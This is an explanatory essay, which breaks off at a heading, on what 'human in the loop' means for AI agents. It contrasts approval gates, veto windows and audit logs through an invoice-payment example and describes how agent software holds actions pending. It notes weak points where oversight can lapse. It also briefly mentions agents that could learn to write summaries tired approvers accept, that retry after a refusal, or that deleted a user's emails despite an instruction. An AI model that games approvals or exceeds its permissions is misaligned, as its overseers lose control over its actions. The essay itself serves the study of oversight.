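# What "human in the loop" means in AI systems: actions that wait for a decision, and logs read afterwards

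## Where the phrase comes from and how it loosened

"Human in the loop" describes automated systems that leave part of the work to a person. Control engineers were using the phrase by 1965. Military writers later applied it to armed robots, and machine-learning researchers apply it to people who correct a model during training. It is now also a common assurance about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by acting on other software, such as by sending messages, paying bills or deleting files. The assurance is hard to evaluate because the same label covers arrangements that give the person very different powers.

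Consider a company whose agent handles supplier invoices. At 10:00 on a Tuesday the agent reads an invoice for $4,800 and finds a request to pay it into a new bank account. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have written the request. The agent prepares the payment, and what happens next depends on how the company has set up the software:

- The payment waits until a clerk approves it. If the clerk is away until Thursday, it waits until Thursday.
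- The payment goes out at 10:30 unless the clerk stops it.
- The payment goes out at 10:00, and the software adds a line to a log that the clerk reads on Friday.
- The payment goes out at 10:00 while the clerk sits in the same office, busy with something else.

All four get called "human in the loop".

A few terms help to keep these cases apart. The payment, with its exact amount and account number, is a proposed action from the time the agent asks to make it until the agent makes it. Where the payment waits for approval, the software holds it in a pending state. This state is recorded and visible to the clerk, and the money cannot move until the clerk decides. The message that asks the clerk for a yes or no is an approval prompt. The half hour before 10:30 is a veto window. The Friday log is an audit trail, a record of past actions kept for later examination. The clerk who merely shares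 the office has none of these.

### The loop in control engineering

The loop was originally a literal one, in which a signal travelled round through the machine and the person controlling it. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, traces it to the 1940s, when engineers in Britain and the United States first described the person steering a tank or an aircraft with the same kinds of equations they used for the machinery. For example, an operator sees that a gun points too far left and moves a control. The gun swings, and the operator sees a smaller error and corrects again. By 1965 researchers had noticed that operators adapt to whatever they control, so that person and machine together behave in much the same way from one machine to the next. They began to model the pair as a unit.

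In this sense nobody could be in the loop by sitting nearby. Take the gunner away and nothing corrects the gun.

Computers then took over the moment-to-moment corrections while a person supervised, an arrangement Sheridan calls supervisory control. A remote robot does simple tasks by itself, using its own sensors, while a supervisor somewhere else sets its goals and limits, typically as rules of the form "if you sense this, do that, otherwise do something else". The two communicate continually. For example, an undersea arm unscrewing a nut sends pictures and force readings up the cable to the supervisor, who sends back "stop" or "try the next bolt". There is a loop only because the supervisor's instructions return to the arm and change how it moves.

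The phrase was in use by the time Pedelty (1965) wrote *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, a report to NASA. Pedelty sorted control systems roughly into closed-loop systems with no human in the loop and systems with one. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to abandon the phrase, but grants in *The End of the Loop* that this two-way division described people's dealings with machines well enough for many years.

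### Aviation, weapons and training data

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three sources of the phrase's present meaning, all of which now apply to the person who uses an AI agent. Aviation contributed the duty to prevent unintended harm, the debate on autonomous weapons the duty to authorise consequential actions, and machine learning the idea that the person's responses can train the model further.

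In aviation, the worry was attention, because an autopilot flies well for hours and the pilot has to notice when it stops doing so. Mitchell and colleagues take their central idea from a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on what she called an irony of automation: the more the automatic system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness decay, so the operator is least ready when the system fails. When researchers in this field wrote that a pilot was "out of the loop", they mostly meant that the pilot had lost track of what the aircraft was doing, though the pilot might still have full authority to take the controls. They had separate terms for authority. Under "management by consent", the automation needs the pilot's agreement before it begins certain steps, while under "management by exception", it carries on unless the pilot objects. The payment that waits for approval works like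 the first, and the payment with a veto window works like the second.

The weapons debate was about permission to use force. A 2012 report by Human Rights Watch, which DiNapoli quotes, gave the definitions that many later writers repeat. A weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. It has a human on the loop if it can do both on its own while an operator watches and can override it. If it needs no human input, the human is out of the loop. By this standard, only the payment that waits for approval has a human in the loop. The payment with a veto window has a human on the loop, and in the other two cases the human is out of the loop.

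People were already using the phrase more loosely than that. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) describes the Aegis system, which defends US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft. In its semi-automatic mode, people work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what. In another mode, they only set priorities, such as targeting bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In a third, operators receive data but the system works without them. In the last, the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit. People can override Aegis in every mode, so an official could truthfully say that a human has the power to intervene in any of them.

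Singer concluded that being "in the loop" had shrunk to a veto that crews were reluctant to use. His main example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The example does not quite fit, because by Singer's own account the ship's Aegis system was in semi-automatic mode that day and the crew authorised the shot. Approval is a stronger power than a veto, but the crew used it to agree with a computer display that marked the airliner as a probable fighter, even though the plane's course, speed and radio signal all pointed to a civilian flight. Singer's other example, the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied planes in 2003, fits better because those crews had only a few seconds.

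He is more persuasive on how the phrase loosened. Officials kept repeating that humans would always be in the loop, even as they made exceptions, each with a practical argument behind it. An enemy might jam the radio link, so the robot needed a fallback for when it could not reach an operator. Incoming mortar rounds left no time for a human decision. A sniper might escape while someone decided whether to fire back.

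Even careful organisations used the phrase loosely. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch (2013) told the press that a new Defense Department directive required a human being to be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. In a review of the directive published that month with a Harvard law clinic, Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the directive used a different term, "semi-autonomous weapon system". DiNapoli wrote thirteen years later that the loop concept appears nowhere in the department's policy. Some commanders have since openly abandoned the commitment to keep a human in the loop. In 2020 the general in charge of North American air defence told senators that the military had to get away from the "human in the loop" and move to a "human on the loop", so that machines could do what machines do faster.

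Machine learning gave the person in the loop another job, which is to label examples or correct a model's answers. The training process uses these corrections to change the model. This is still a loop, because the person's input returns to the system, but it works more slowly. If the clerk waits until Friday to mark Tuesday's $4,800 payment as a mistake, the agent may handle the next such invoice better, but the money has already gone.

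Mitchell and colleagues define "human in the loop" broadly enough to include giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data, and a clerk who presses "approve" may now be doing all of these at once. The clerk is supposed to catch the fraud and authorise the payment, and the developer may later count the approval as evidence that the agent did well. Mitchell and colleagues worry about that last use because clerks who answer many prompts pay less attention to each (approval fatigue), and an agent whose training rewards approvals could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. They describe this as a potential effect and do not report measuring it in a deployed agent. Their proposed remedies include both of the main arrangements in the invoice example. "Action gating" makes the agent stop for explicit verification before a consequential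 step, and audits compare the agent's account of what it did with the raw log of its actions.

### The charge of "humanwashing"

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, put much of the blame on the word "loop", which has two meanings. A colleague who keeps you in the loop sends you information, such as a copy of an email, and usually doesn't expect you to act on it. A control loop normally produces decisions that change what the machine does next. Because one word covers both, a company can merely keep a person informed and get credit for giving them control. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, meaning language that puts a product in the best light and leaves out the awkward facts.

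The invoice example partly supports Wilson and colleagues. A clerk who reads the log on Friday is in the loop in the colleague's sense, but not in the engineer's sense for Tuesday's payment. The paper gives little evidence of how often companies exploit this ambiguity. Wilson and colleagues say that claims about the safety of a human in the loop are pervasive online, but they don't count products or documents, and they leave surveys and workplace observation to future work. Their history is also slightly too simple. They acknowledge that aviation researchers were using "out of the loop" mainly about information in 1995, so the informational sense was already in the technical literature and did not simply come from office talk.

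They also make a stronger claim, that the metaphor is wrong for AI decision systems even when it is used carefully. Sheridan's robot sends information to a person and receives instructions back. A decision system, such as a medical triage tool, draws on information from many places, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to be sent back to each of them. They argue that there is no loop without this return path. They allow an exception for interactive machine learning, where people's feedback does return to the model, but add that the purpose there is learning, not oversight.

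That may be right about triage tools, but it applies less well to agents. An agent that pays invoices is closer to the undersea arm: it reads from some software, acts on other software, and can stop in between for an instruction. When a payment waits for approval, the clerk receives its details and sends back an answer that determines whether the software pays, so there is a return path. The veto window has one too, though silence counts as approval. With the Friday log, the clerk's instructions can affect later payments or begin an attempt to recover this one, but they arrive too late to prevent it. The clerk who happens to be in the office has no return path. Taken literally, then, the metaphor distinguishes the four arrangements quite well, and for agents the problem is mostly careless use. Wilson and colleagues come close to saying this when they ask designers to settle, among other questions,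 whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction first.

Even when the phrase is used carefully, somebody has to decide where the loop begins and ends, as DiNapoli points out. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop, only watching, if it is keeping the distance. Similarly, a manager who decided in January that the agent could pay any invoice under $5,000 is in the loop for accounts payable as a whole, but had no part in the payment it made on Tuesday. James Baker, in a 2020 book that DiNapoli cites, even says that a human is always in the loop with AI, because a human wrote the initial code and chose to deploy it. On that reading, all four arrangements qualify, as does every other program in use. Tying the phrase to one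 proposed action at a time removes most of this problem. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price did something similar in 2023 when they defined the human in the loop as someone involved in a single, particular decision, though they acknowledge that "involved" still includes people whom others would place on the loop.

The phrase also sets no standard for what the person does, and this limit is harder to get round. DiNapoli borrows an example from the campaign group Article 36, in which an operator presses the fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else. That operator is in the loop, and so is a clerk who approves the $4,800 without looking at the account number. DiNapoli would instead require "meaningful human control", which at least makes explicit that the person's involvement must be meaningful. That term has critics too, some of whom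 Wilson and colleagues cite, and someone still has to define what a clerk must know, and have time to check, before an approval counts as meaningful.

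## When a person's decision is necessary and when it is only possible

Before anyone can judge how much a clerk's approval is worth, they need to know whether the $4,800 goes out if the clerk does nothing. That depends on how the software works, not on how diligent the clerk is. The company could find out by giving the clerk a week off and checking whether the money still leaves its bank account.

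*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person's role by whether a decision process needs that person's contribution or only allows it. A person H is in the loop of a process P if and only if, unless H contributes, "no causal chain manifestation of P can effectively generate a decision output". A causal chain manifestation is one way the process could run from input to result, so if a clerk is in the loop, every possible route to a payment passes through the clerk. H is on the loop if and only if "all default causal chain manifestations of P effectively generate a decision output" and there is some possible run in which H steps in and prevents, changes or overrides the output or the process itself. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process steps in. Both definitions add that H has the role because the condition holds. Baum and Laux call the person in the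 loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch.

An agent can read an invoice, choose the account and fill in the transfer form with nobody present. If the money still cannot move without a clerk's signature, the clerk's decision is necessary, however routine signing has become.

Like Human Rights Watch's definitions, Baum and Laux's put the clerk in the loop under an approval rule and on the loop under a veto window. The two can feel identical to a clerk who reads every payment for a week, stops one and lets the rest go, because the same payments go out either way. Baum and Laux note that a person who uses a veto becomes causally necessary for that particular outcome, as an approver is for every outcome. But if the clerk is ill, payments pile up under the approval rule, while under the veto rule they all go out, including the one the clerk would have stopped. For the same reason, an approval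 prompt that expires after 48 hours and then lets the payment through is a 48-hour veto window.

The definition of a gate needs a small change so that H can stand for a role that several people can fill. If either of two clerks may approve a payment, neither is strictly necessary, because the other could do it. Under a literal reading of the current definition, nobody is then in the loop, even though no payment can go out without a person's approval.

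The definition of a switch has the opposite problem. Almost anyone can meet it, because it requires only that some effective intervention be possible. The clerk who shares the office could pull the computer's plug at 9:59, which would arguably put that clerk on the loop. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) require more for effective oversight. The person needs the causal power to make a relevant difference, which excludes mere observers and people with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The person must also know enough to recognise a risk and act on it. The clerk could stop the payment but doesn't meet this second requirement, because the clerk doesn't know that a payment is about to go out.

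### Before the effect or after it

Baum and Laux sort people on the loop by when they can act. A synchronous reviewer watches the system run and can step in immediately, like the clerk with the veto window. An asynchronous reviewer reads records periodically and changes how the system behaves in future, like the clerk with the Friday log. A person with anticipatory control sets limits before the system acts, like the manager who decided in January that the agent could pay any invoice under $5,000. The manager's decision counts as anticipatory control only if the manager can look at the results and revise the limit. Baum and Laux regard a choice nobody can revisit as ordinary design.

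Review is synchronous if it happens before the action takes effect and asynchronous if it happens afterwards, however quickly the person responds. Suppose the software collects the week's payments and sends them on Friday evening, except any the clerk removes that afternoon. The clerk can then stop payment of the suspicious invoice three days after the agent chose to pay it. Baum and Laux call this "synchronous with latency". If the clerk instead reads the log ten seconds after an irrevocable transfer, the review is asynchronous because the clerk can no longer stop the payment.

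Their example of latency is somewhat unclear. They describe decisions that the system releases "only after batch review" and class the reviewer as on the loop. That classification fits only if the batch leaves by default. If the batch must wait for the reviewer to release it, the reviewer is a gate under their definition.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver's decision is necessary for lane changes and only possible for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand has anticipatory control. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives a general rule for such cases. If the time available for a decision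 is shorter than a competent person needs to review it, approval of each action is not an option, so the designer can either let the system act or leave the step unautomated.

It can be hard to tell when an action takes effect. The agent may send a payment order at 10:00, the bank may process it at noon, and the recipient may withdraw the cash on Wednesday. If the company can cancel the order until noon, a clerk who checks the log at 10:45 effectively has a veto. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that organisations work this out before deployment by labelling each class of action as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. It also recommends describing "undo" by its consequences, because restoring a local file does not withdraw a release that has already gone out.

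Baum and Laux's scheme also leaves out recovery. Their asynchronous reviewer influences later decisions but doesn't change the one already made, whereas a clerk who finds Tuesday's payment on Friday can also call the bank and try to get the money back. Sterz and colleagues explicitly count reversing faulty decisions as part of oversight, and reversal is the main benefit a log can offer once a payment has gone out.

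### Levels 5, 6 and 7

Engineers drew the line between approval and veto long before there were AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. In the simplified version that Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces, the computer gives no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. The next three levels are the ones that matter for the invoice:

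- At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out.
- At level 7, the computer acts and then must inform the person.

At level 8 the computer informs the person only on request, at level 9 it does so only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

At level 5 the system acts only if a person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes, and at level 7 it acts and then notifies the person. The numbering makes both changes look like ordinary steps. Baum and Laux, working from the version of the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, object that the step from 5 to 6 changes the person's causal role "in kind, not merely in degree". That seems right, but they give too little attention to the step from 6 to 7. They say that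 synchronous and asynchronous reviewers differ in latency and not in kind, although they also say that only a synchronous reviewer can change the particular decision. An alert clerk can keep the whole $4,800 at level 6 but can only try to get it back at level 7. If the payment is irreversible, the clerk loses more power between levels 6 and 7 than between levels 5 and 6.

| Arrangement | If the clerk does nothing | Role in Baum and Laux's terms | Level |
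|---|---|---|---|
| Payment waits for approval | The money stays put | In the loop (gate) | 5 |
| Payment goes out at 10:30 unless stopped | The money goes at 10:30 | On the loop (switch), synchronous | 6 |
| Payment goes out at 10:00, clerk reads the log on Friday | The money goes at 10:00 | On the loop (switch), asynchronous | 7 if the software sends the clerk the log, 8 if the clerk has to open it |
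| Payment goes out at 10:00, clerk is in the office | The money goes at 10:00 | None, unless the clerk has some way to intervene | 8 to 10, depending on what the software discloses |

A person's decision can be necessary even when there is little time to make it. When two aircraft are on course to collide, a warning system tells the pilots to climb, and they should begin within five seconds. Inagaki places the system at level 4 because it has no mechanical means of moving the aircraft, so the pilots must act for the aircraft to climb. The clerk with a veto window has half an hour, but the action goes ahead if the clerk does nothing.

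Requiring a person's decision is dangerous when doing nothing is the worst outcome, because nothing happens if the person forgets. Inagaki's example is a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots responded at once to a terrain warning but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract them could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Leaving an invoice unpaid is usually much safer than leaving speed brakes extended, so an agent that pays invoices can usually wait for approval, but one that shuts off a leaking valve might need to act without waiting.

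A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the software has automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore separated four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An invoice agent might do the first two by itself and wait for approval only at the end, leaving the clerk to decide from whatever the agent presents. Baum and Laux distinguish the causal question from whether the person could have reached the same judgment by independent means. A judge given a computer's risk score can still read the case file, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display has no independent way to check them. A clerk who phones the supplier on a number from last year's contract also has an independent source. Approval from a clerk who reads only the agent's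 summary is just as necessary, but that clerk can contribute much less to the decision.

Shneiderman (2020) also criticises the ladder, arguing that automation and human control are separate dimensions and that designers should aim for high levels of both. For example, when an agent's payments need a clerk's approval, the agent can do nearly all the work of preparing a payment while the clerk keeps full control over whether it happens.

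### A worked comparison of approval and a log

The company can know that payments wait for the clerk's approval without knowing how many bad payments the clerk will stop. Some invented figures show what matters in choosing between requiring approval and reading a log afterwards.

Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 payments of $4,800 each, and 10 are wrong. If the clerk must approve each payment before it goes out and refuses 60% of the wrong ones, the company saves $28,800. If the clerk instead reads a log after the payments go out, the clerk has more time and finds 90% of the wrong ones, which total $43,200. The company saves $8,640 if it can recover only 20% of that money by then, and $41,040 if it can recover 95%.

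The general rule is short. If *n* payments are wrong, a gate with catch rate *c* saves *c* × *n* of them. A log reader with detection rate *d* and recoverable share *r* saves *d* × *r* × *n*. The number of wrong payments cancels out, so the gate prevents more loss when

*c* > *d* × *r*.

If an approver catches 60% of wrong payments and a log reader detects 90% afterwards, the two arrangements save the same amount when the company can recover two thirds of the money. When recovery is poor, a better reader helps little. At a 20% recovery rate, even a reader who finds every wrong payment saves only 20% of the money, less than an inattentive approver who catches one wrong payment in four would save.

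Other papers give similar advice without numbers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important of five criteria for how far to automate an action, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls for more evidence and more independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

The recoverable share is the least certain figure in the calculation, because it depends on what went wrong and usually falls as days pass. An honest supplier will probably return a duplicate payment, but a fraudster will not, so an average of 95% might mostly reflect mistakes that were never very serious. The figure of six for the gate may also be too optimistic, because an agent can try again after a refusal. *agent-risk* (2026) reports that simpler ways of reading the logs, such as counting retries as stops, misjudged the harm under automatic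 gates that allowed retries.

Approval also delays the 990 good payments. At a 20% recovery rate, approval saves 4.2 more payments than the log, worth $20,160, or about $20 for each good payment. If the average delay costs the company less than that in late fees, lost discounts or annoyed suppliers, approval is still the better choice. This assumes that the clerk's reading time costs the same in both arrangements and that the clerk refuses no good payments by mistake. At a 95% recovery rate, approval saves $12,240 less than the log, even without counting the delays.

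Reading the log can prevent more later errors than the gate does. Suppose the wrong payments share a cause, such as a false account number in a supplier's record, and each one the clerk finds leads to a correction that prevents *x* future errors. An approver who refuses a payment also learns about the fault, so the log's advantage comes only from the extra errors found in it. With 20% recovery, the gate is then worth 6 + 6*x* payments and the log 1.8 + 9*x*. The log is worth more if each discovery prevents more than 1.4 later errors, which is plausible for a fault that recurs every week but much less so for ten unrelated frauds.

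A company does not have to choose one arrangement for every payment, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of how much to review. Let *a* be the share of actions that go out without review, *k* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* the extent to which errors spread through later unreviewed actions. The model's solution corresponds to an expected cost per action of

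*k*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

If errors do not spread, *β* is zero, and the best policy is to review every action if the harm per action (*h*) exceeds the cost of review (*k*), and otherwise to review none. If errors do spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is (*k* − *h*) / (2*βh*), provided that this falls between 0 and 1. In the paper's example of a low-stakes agent, the harm per action is a third of the review cost and the best unreviewed share is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions.

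The paper presents this as a conceptual model, not an estimate, and its threshold holds only if review removes all the harm. With a catch rate of 60% and no spreading, a review prevents only 0.6*h*, so the harm would have to be about 1.7 times the review cost before reviewing everything made sense.

The model also gives no rule for choosing which fifth to review. *CASEL* (2026) makes that choice one action at a time. Before each step, a controlling program picks one of six options: act directly, verify, try the action in a sandbox, ask for clarification, ask for approval, or abstain. For each option, it multiplies the remaining probability of failure by the severity of the consequences, adds penalties for computing and interaction, and picks the lowest total. An $80 payment to a familiar account might go out immediately, while the $4,800 payment to a new one waits. The program cannot observe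 the true probability of failure, so it has to use an estimate. If it underestimates the risk of the fraudulent invoice, the payment can go out without the clerk being prompted.

### Whether an approver is an overseer

Baum and Laux also claim, more contentiously, that a person who must approve everything is not, in that capacity, an overseer. They define a human overseer as someone who is "systematically prepared for" consciously monitoring a process, and who is in a position to monitor it and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They say that an overseer, as such, is not a necessary link in the default chain, and that someone whose action the process requires is an actor within it, "a component of the machine's operational logic". They use this distinction to argue that EU law's requirement for oversight differs from a requirement for a human in the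 decision chain.

If every invoice needs a clerk's approval before it goes out, a careful clerk holds everybody up, and the job can become keeping the queue short. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the incentives that undermine oversight. Baum and Laux also worry that people who run a process find it harder to view it critically.

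These are good reasons to expect poor oversight from approvers, but they do not show that approval cannot be oversight. The definition of an overseer does not mention whether the process would run without the person. A trained clerk who sees the full account details and has the authority to refuse seems to meet every part of it. Baum and Laux can exclude this clerk only by assuming that oversight is by definition external to the decision chain, which is the point in dispute. Sterz and colleagues, including Baum, do not make that assumption. They require causal power, sufficient knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. An approver can have all four, and has more causal power than someone whose veto lapses after thirty minutes.

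DiNapoli's cruise-control problem applies here too, because the claim depends on where the process begins and ends. Baum and Laux accept this for gates and switches generally. If the process is "the company pays an invoice", the clerk is a component of it. If it is "the agent proposes a payment", the agent finishes without help and the clerk checks the result from outside, although the clerk's refusal is the same act under both descriptions.

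Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles but insist that the roles stay distinct. Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Laux, say the same about their framework, in which the people represent roles and not individuals. Their example is a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, notices that its output is wrong, overrides it and reports the pattern to others. Similarly, a clerk who has approved payments all morning might notice that three suppliers have changed banks in the same week, and pause the agent. This should count as oversight even though the clerk had also been approving the payments.

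The practical part of the warning still holds, because an approver sees one payment at a time and some faults appear only across hundreds. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from two other kinds. Systemic oversight looks for problems such as a gradual decline in accuracy, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Baum and Laux suggest giving one of these other two kinds to somebody independent when the person overseeing single outputs has to do both jobs. In the invoice office, a colleague who approves nothing could compare a month of approvals with the supplier records. Baum and Laux also suggest that the software show people where their judgment conflicts with an independent benchmark. For example, the prompt could display the supplier's old account number beside the new one.

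Adding a second person can also diffuse responsibility, as Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. A clerk who knows that a colleague will review the payments at the end of the month may check them less carefully beforehand.

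## How software makes an action wait for a person

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To pay an invoice, it writes a short structured request, called a tool call, that names a function such as "send payment" and gives the amount and account number. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and makes the transfer. A developer can program that software to hold the request and ask a clerk before sending the money.

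The $4,800 payment is "proposed" when the model writes the request, and "pending" once the software has stored the request and stopped. It stays pending until the clerk approves, edits or denies it, or a time limit expires. If the clerk approves it, with or without edits, the software makes the transfer and marks the payment "executed".

### From proposal to payment

The software first has to store the proposal somewhere that will survive a restart, because the clerk may not answer for two days and a program that simply waits may not last that long. On one of Amazon's services for running agents, a program loses its session after 15 minutes if waiting for a reviewer keeps it from answering routine health checks, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. LangChain's tools for building agents avoid this problem by saving a checkpoint of the agent's state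 at each "interrupt". The clerk can refresh the page or answer from another screen, and the agent resumes where it stopped. The cloud company Cloudflare's waitForApproval function can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running, according to Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*.

Agents that write and run their own code need a further step, because the code may already have done several things before it reaches the action that needs approval. Cloudflare's software records the pending call with its arguments and ends the run. After approval, it reruns the code from the start but takes the results of finished calls from a log. Without the log, an agent that had emailed the supplier before proposing the payment would send the email again.

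The stop also has to happen outside the model. In one arrangement AWS describes, the workflow issues a token and pauses. A separate approval application shows the clerk the payment, then sends the token back with the clerk's answer. The application holds the credentials needed to send the token back, and as long as the agent can't access them, nothing the model writes in the meantime can release the money.

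The software has to tell someone that the payment is waiting. AWS recommends saving the full context, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, before notifying the reviewer. It also recommends naming a second reviewer in case the first is away. Sample code from Cloudflare sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24. The software should also record who decided. In the Cloudflare sample, the approve button always gives the approver's name as "admin", so a company that copied the code unchanged could not tell later which clerk had approved a payment.

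The clerk's approval must cover the payment that the software will make. The safest way is to fill in the approval prompt from the stored request and treat any later change by the agent as a new proposal. A prompt filled in from somewhere else, such as the agent's summary, can differ from the request. For example, Cloudflare's sample list of pending approvals has a placeholder amount of zero, with a comment that the real figure would come from the workflow, so a developer who overlooked the comment would show the clerk a card headed "$0" instead of the real amount.

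LangChain gives the reviewer four possible answers:

- *Approve* runs the action as proposed.
- *Edit* runs it with changed details, for example with the supplier's old account number in place of the new one.
- *Reject* stops it and can give the agent a reason.
- *Respond* answers a question from the agent, and no action runs.

The last two are easy to confuse, and LangChain warns against using a response to refuse an action. The model receives a response as the result of a successful call. If the clerk enters "No, this looks like fraud" as a response, the payment does not run, but the agent may go on as if the supplier had been paid. A rejection comes with a default message that the action did not run and that the model should not retry the same call unless the user asks. This is only an instruction, so the agent can still propose the payment again, and the clerk then has to refuse it again.

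When ten payments are waiting for approval at the same time, LangChain requires a separate decision for each, so a clerk can reject a suspicious one and approve the other nine.

Finally, the software must not pay the supplier twice if two clerks press "approve" at the same moment. In Cloudflare's design, the button releases a waiting program, which passes the waiting point only once and then makes the payment. If a payment needs two approvers, the sample code counts the approvals and refuses a second one from the same person. A crash just after the transfer is harder to handle, because the restarted program may have no record of whether the money was sent. Payment services commonly solve this by accepting an identifier with each order and ignoring any order that repeats one.

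### Waiting states in the agent protocols

An agent may use tools or other agents that belong to another company, so a request to wait often has to pass between systems. Two open standards cover these exchanges. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how an agent uses a tool, and Agent2Agent (A2A) defines how one agent hands work to another.

In *Tasks*, a Model Context Protocol extension for long-running work, a task is always in one of five states: working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. The server running the tool must store a task durably before it reports the task to the agent's software. When a task requires input, the server changes its state to "input required" and lists the open questions, and the task stays in that state until each question has an answer. Every question has its own key, which the server may never reuse, and the server should ignore further answers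 to a question that somebody has already answered.

The wait can also be built into an MCP tool. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *input_required*, a tool deploys new software only after an operator confirms. If a call arrives without a confirmation, the tool's code returns a question and stops. The agent's software asks the operator, then calls the tool again with the answer attached. To help the server check that the answer belongs to the request, the protocol lets it attach a string to the question, which the agent's software must not alter. Because the wait is inside the tool, it applies to every agent that calls the tool, including badly configured ones.

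*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes nine task states in A2A, two of which are interruptions, one for missing input and one for missing authorisation. But A2A assumes that neither agent can see how the other works inside. If a company's agent hands an invoice to an outside accounting firm's agent and gets back "input required", the company knows that the other agent needs an answer but can't tell whether it has held the payment or already sent it.

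Neither protocol ensures that a person answers. AG2, a toolkit for building agents, passes an A2A question to a function that the developer writes. In the example in AG2's *Advanced*, the function waits for someone to type a reply, but a function that always returned "yes" would also end the wait. The main MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and the specification explicitly lets developers choose how users interact with tools in each product. An application can therefore run every tool without asking anyone and still comply with MCP.

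An MCP cancellation is also a weak basis for a veto, because the server has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to stop the work. A clerk could press "stop", see an acknowledgement, and later find that the payment had gone out anyway.

### Settings that remove the wait

A single line of code can determine whether a pending action needs a person's approval to proceed, and the most important line is the one that sets what happens when the request expires. AWS recommends that if nobody answers in time, the software should pass the decision to someone else or fall back to a safe action, typically blocking the operation. If the software proceeds instead, the reviewer can only stop the action before the deadline, although the prompt on the screen may look the same.

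A developer can make this change without meaning to. Cloudflare's first example waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense and then processes it, with no instruction for what to do if nobody answers. A later example adds a check that stops the program with an error if the approval is empty. Whether the first program is safe depends on what waitForApproval does when time runs out. If the function stops with an error, the expense stays unpaid, but if it returns an empty answer, the case the later example checks for, the first program pays the expense.

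A standing permission lets later actions run without waiting for a person. The simplest kind is a button marked "don't ask again". Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a toolkit in which developers can let users answer a prompt with "trust", which approves the current call and every later call to the same tool in that session, whatever the details of those calls. If the clerk answers "trust" to an $80 electricity bill, the $4,800 payment to the new account can go out an hour later without a prompt. Developers can prevent this by listing tools that always require a prompt, and "send payment" should be on that list.

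AWS accepts standing permissions for routine operations if each one covers a specific command, resource or form of request, and someone can audit and revoke it. A permission to pay the electricity company up to $100 a month at its existing account number would qualify, but a permission to make any payment would not, because it would remove human oversight from all payments. In either case, the clerk decides when granting the permission, before seeing the payments it will cover.

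An instruction to the model creates no pending state. If a company writes "always ask before paying an invoice" in the agent's prompt, the agent may obey for months, but it can still call the payment function. The software hasn't stored a proposal or suspended a transfer, so payments wait for the clerk only as long as the model follows the instruction. By Baum and Laux's definition, the clerk is not a gate here, because the agent can make a payment without going through the clerk. In 2026, an agent with this kind of instruction deleted emails from its user's inbox.

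Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calls this arrangement cooperative because it depends on an agent that "is configured to ask", and includes the paper's own software in that description. Turan also describes stronger arrangements, in which a gateway is the agent's only path to its outside tools, or the program that runs the agent checks every tool call, including calls to built-in tools. In the strongest arrangement, the agent lacks the ability to act and has to go through something else that has it. For example, an invoice agent might not have the bank password. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, similarly recommend moving permissions out of prompts and into explicit rules that the surrounding software enforces. The company can then inspect or change the rules without changing the model.

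### Choosing which actions wait

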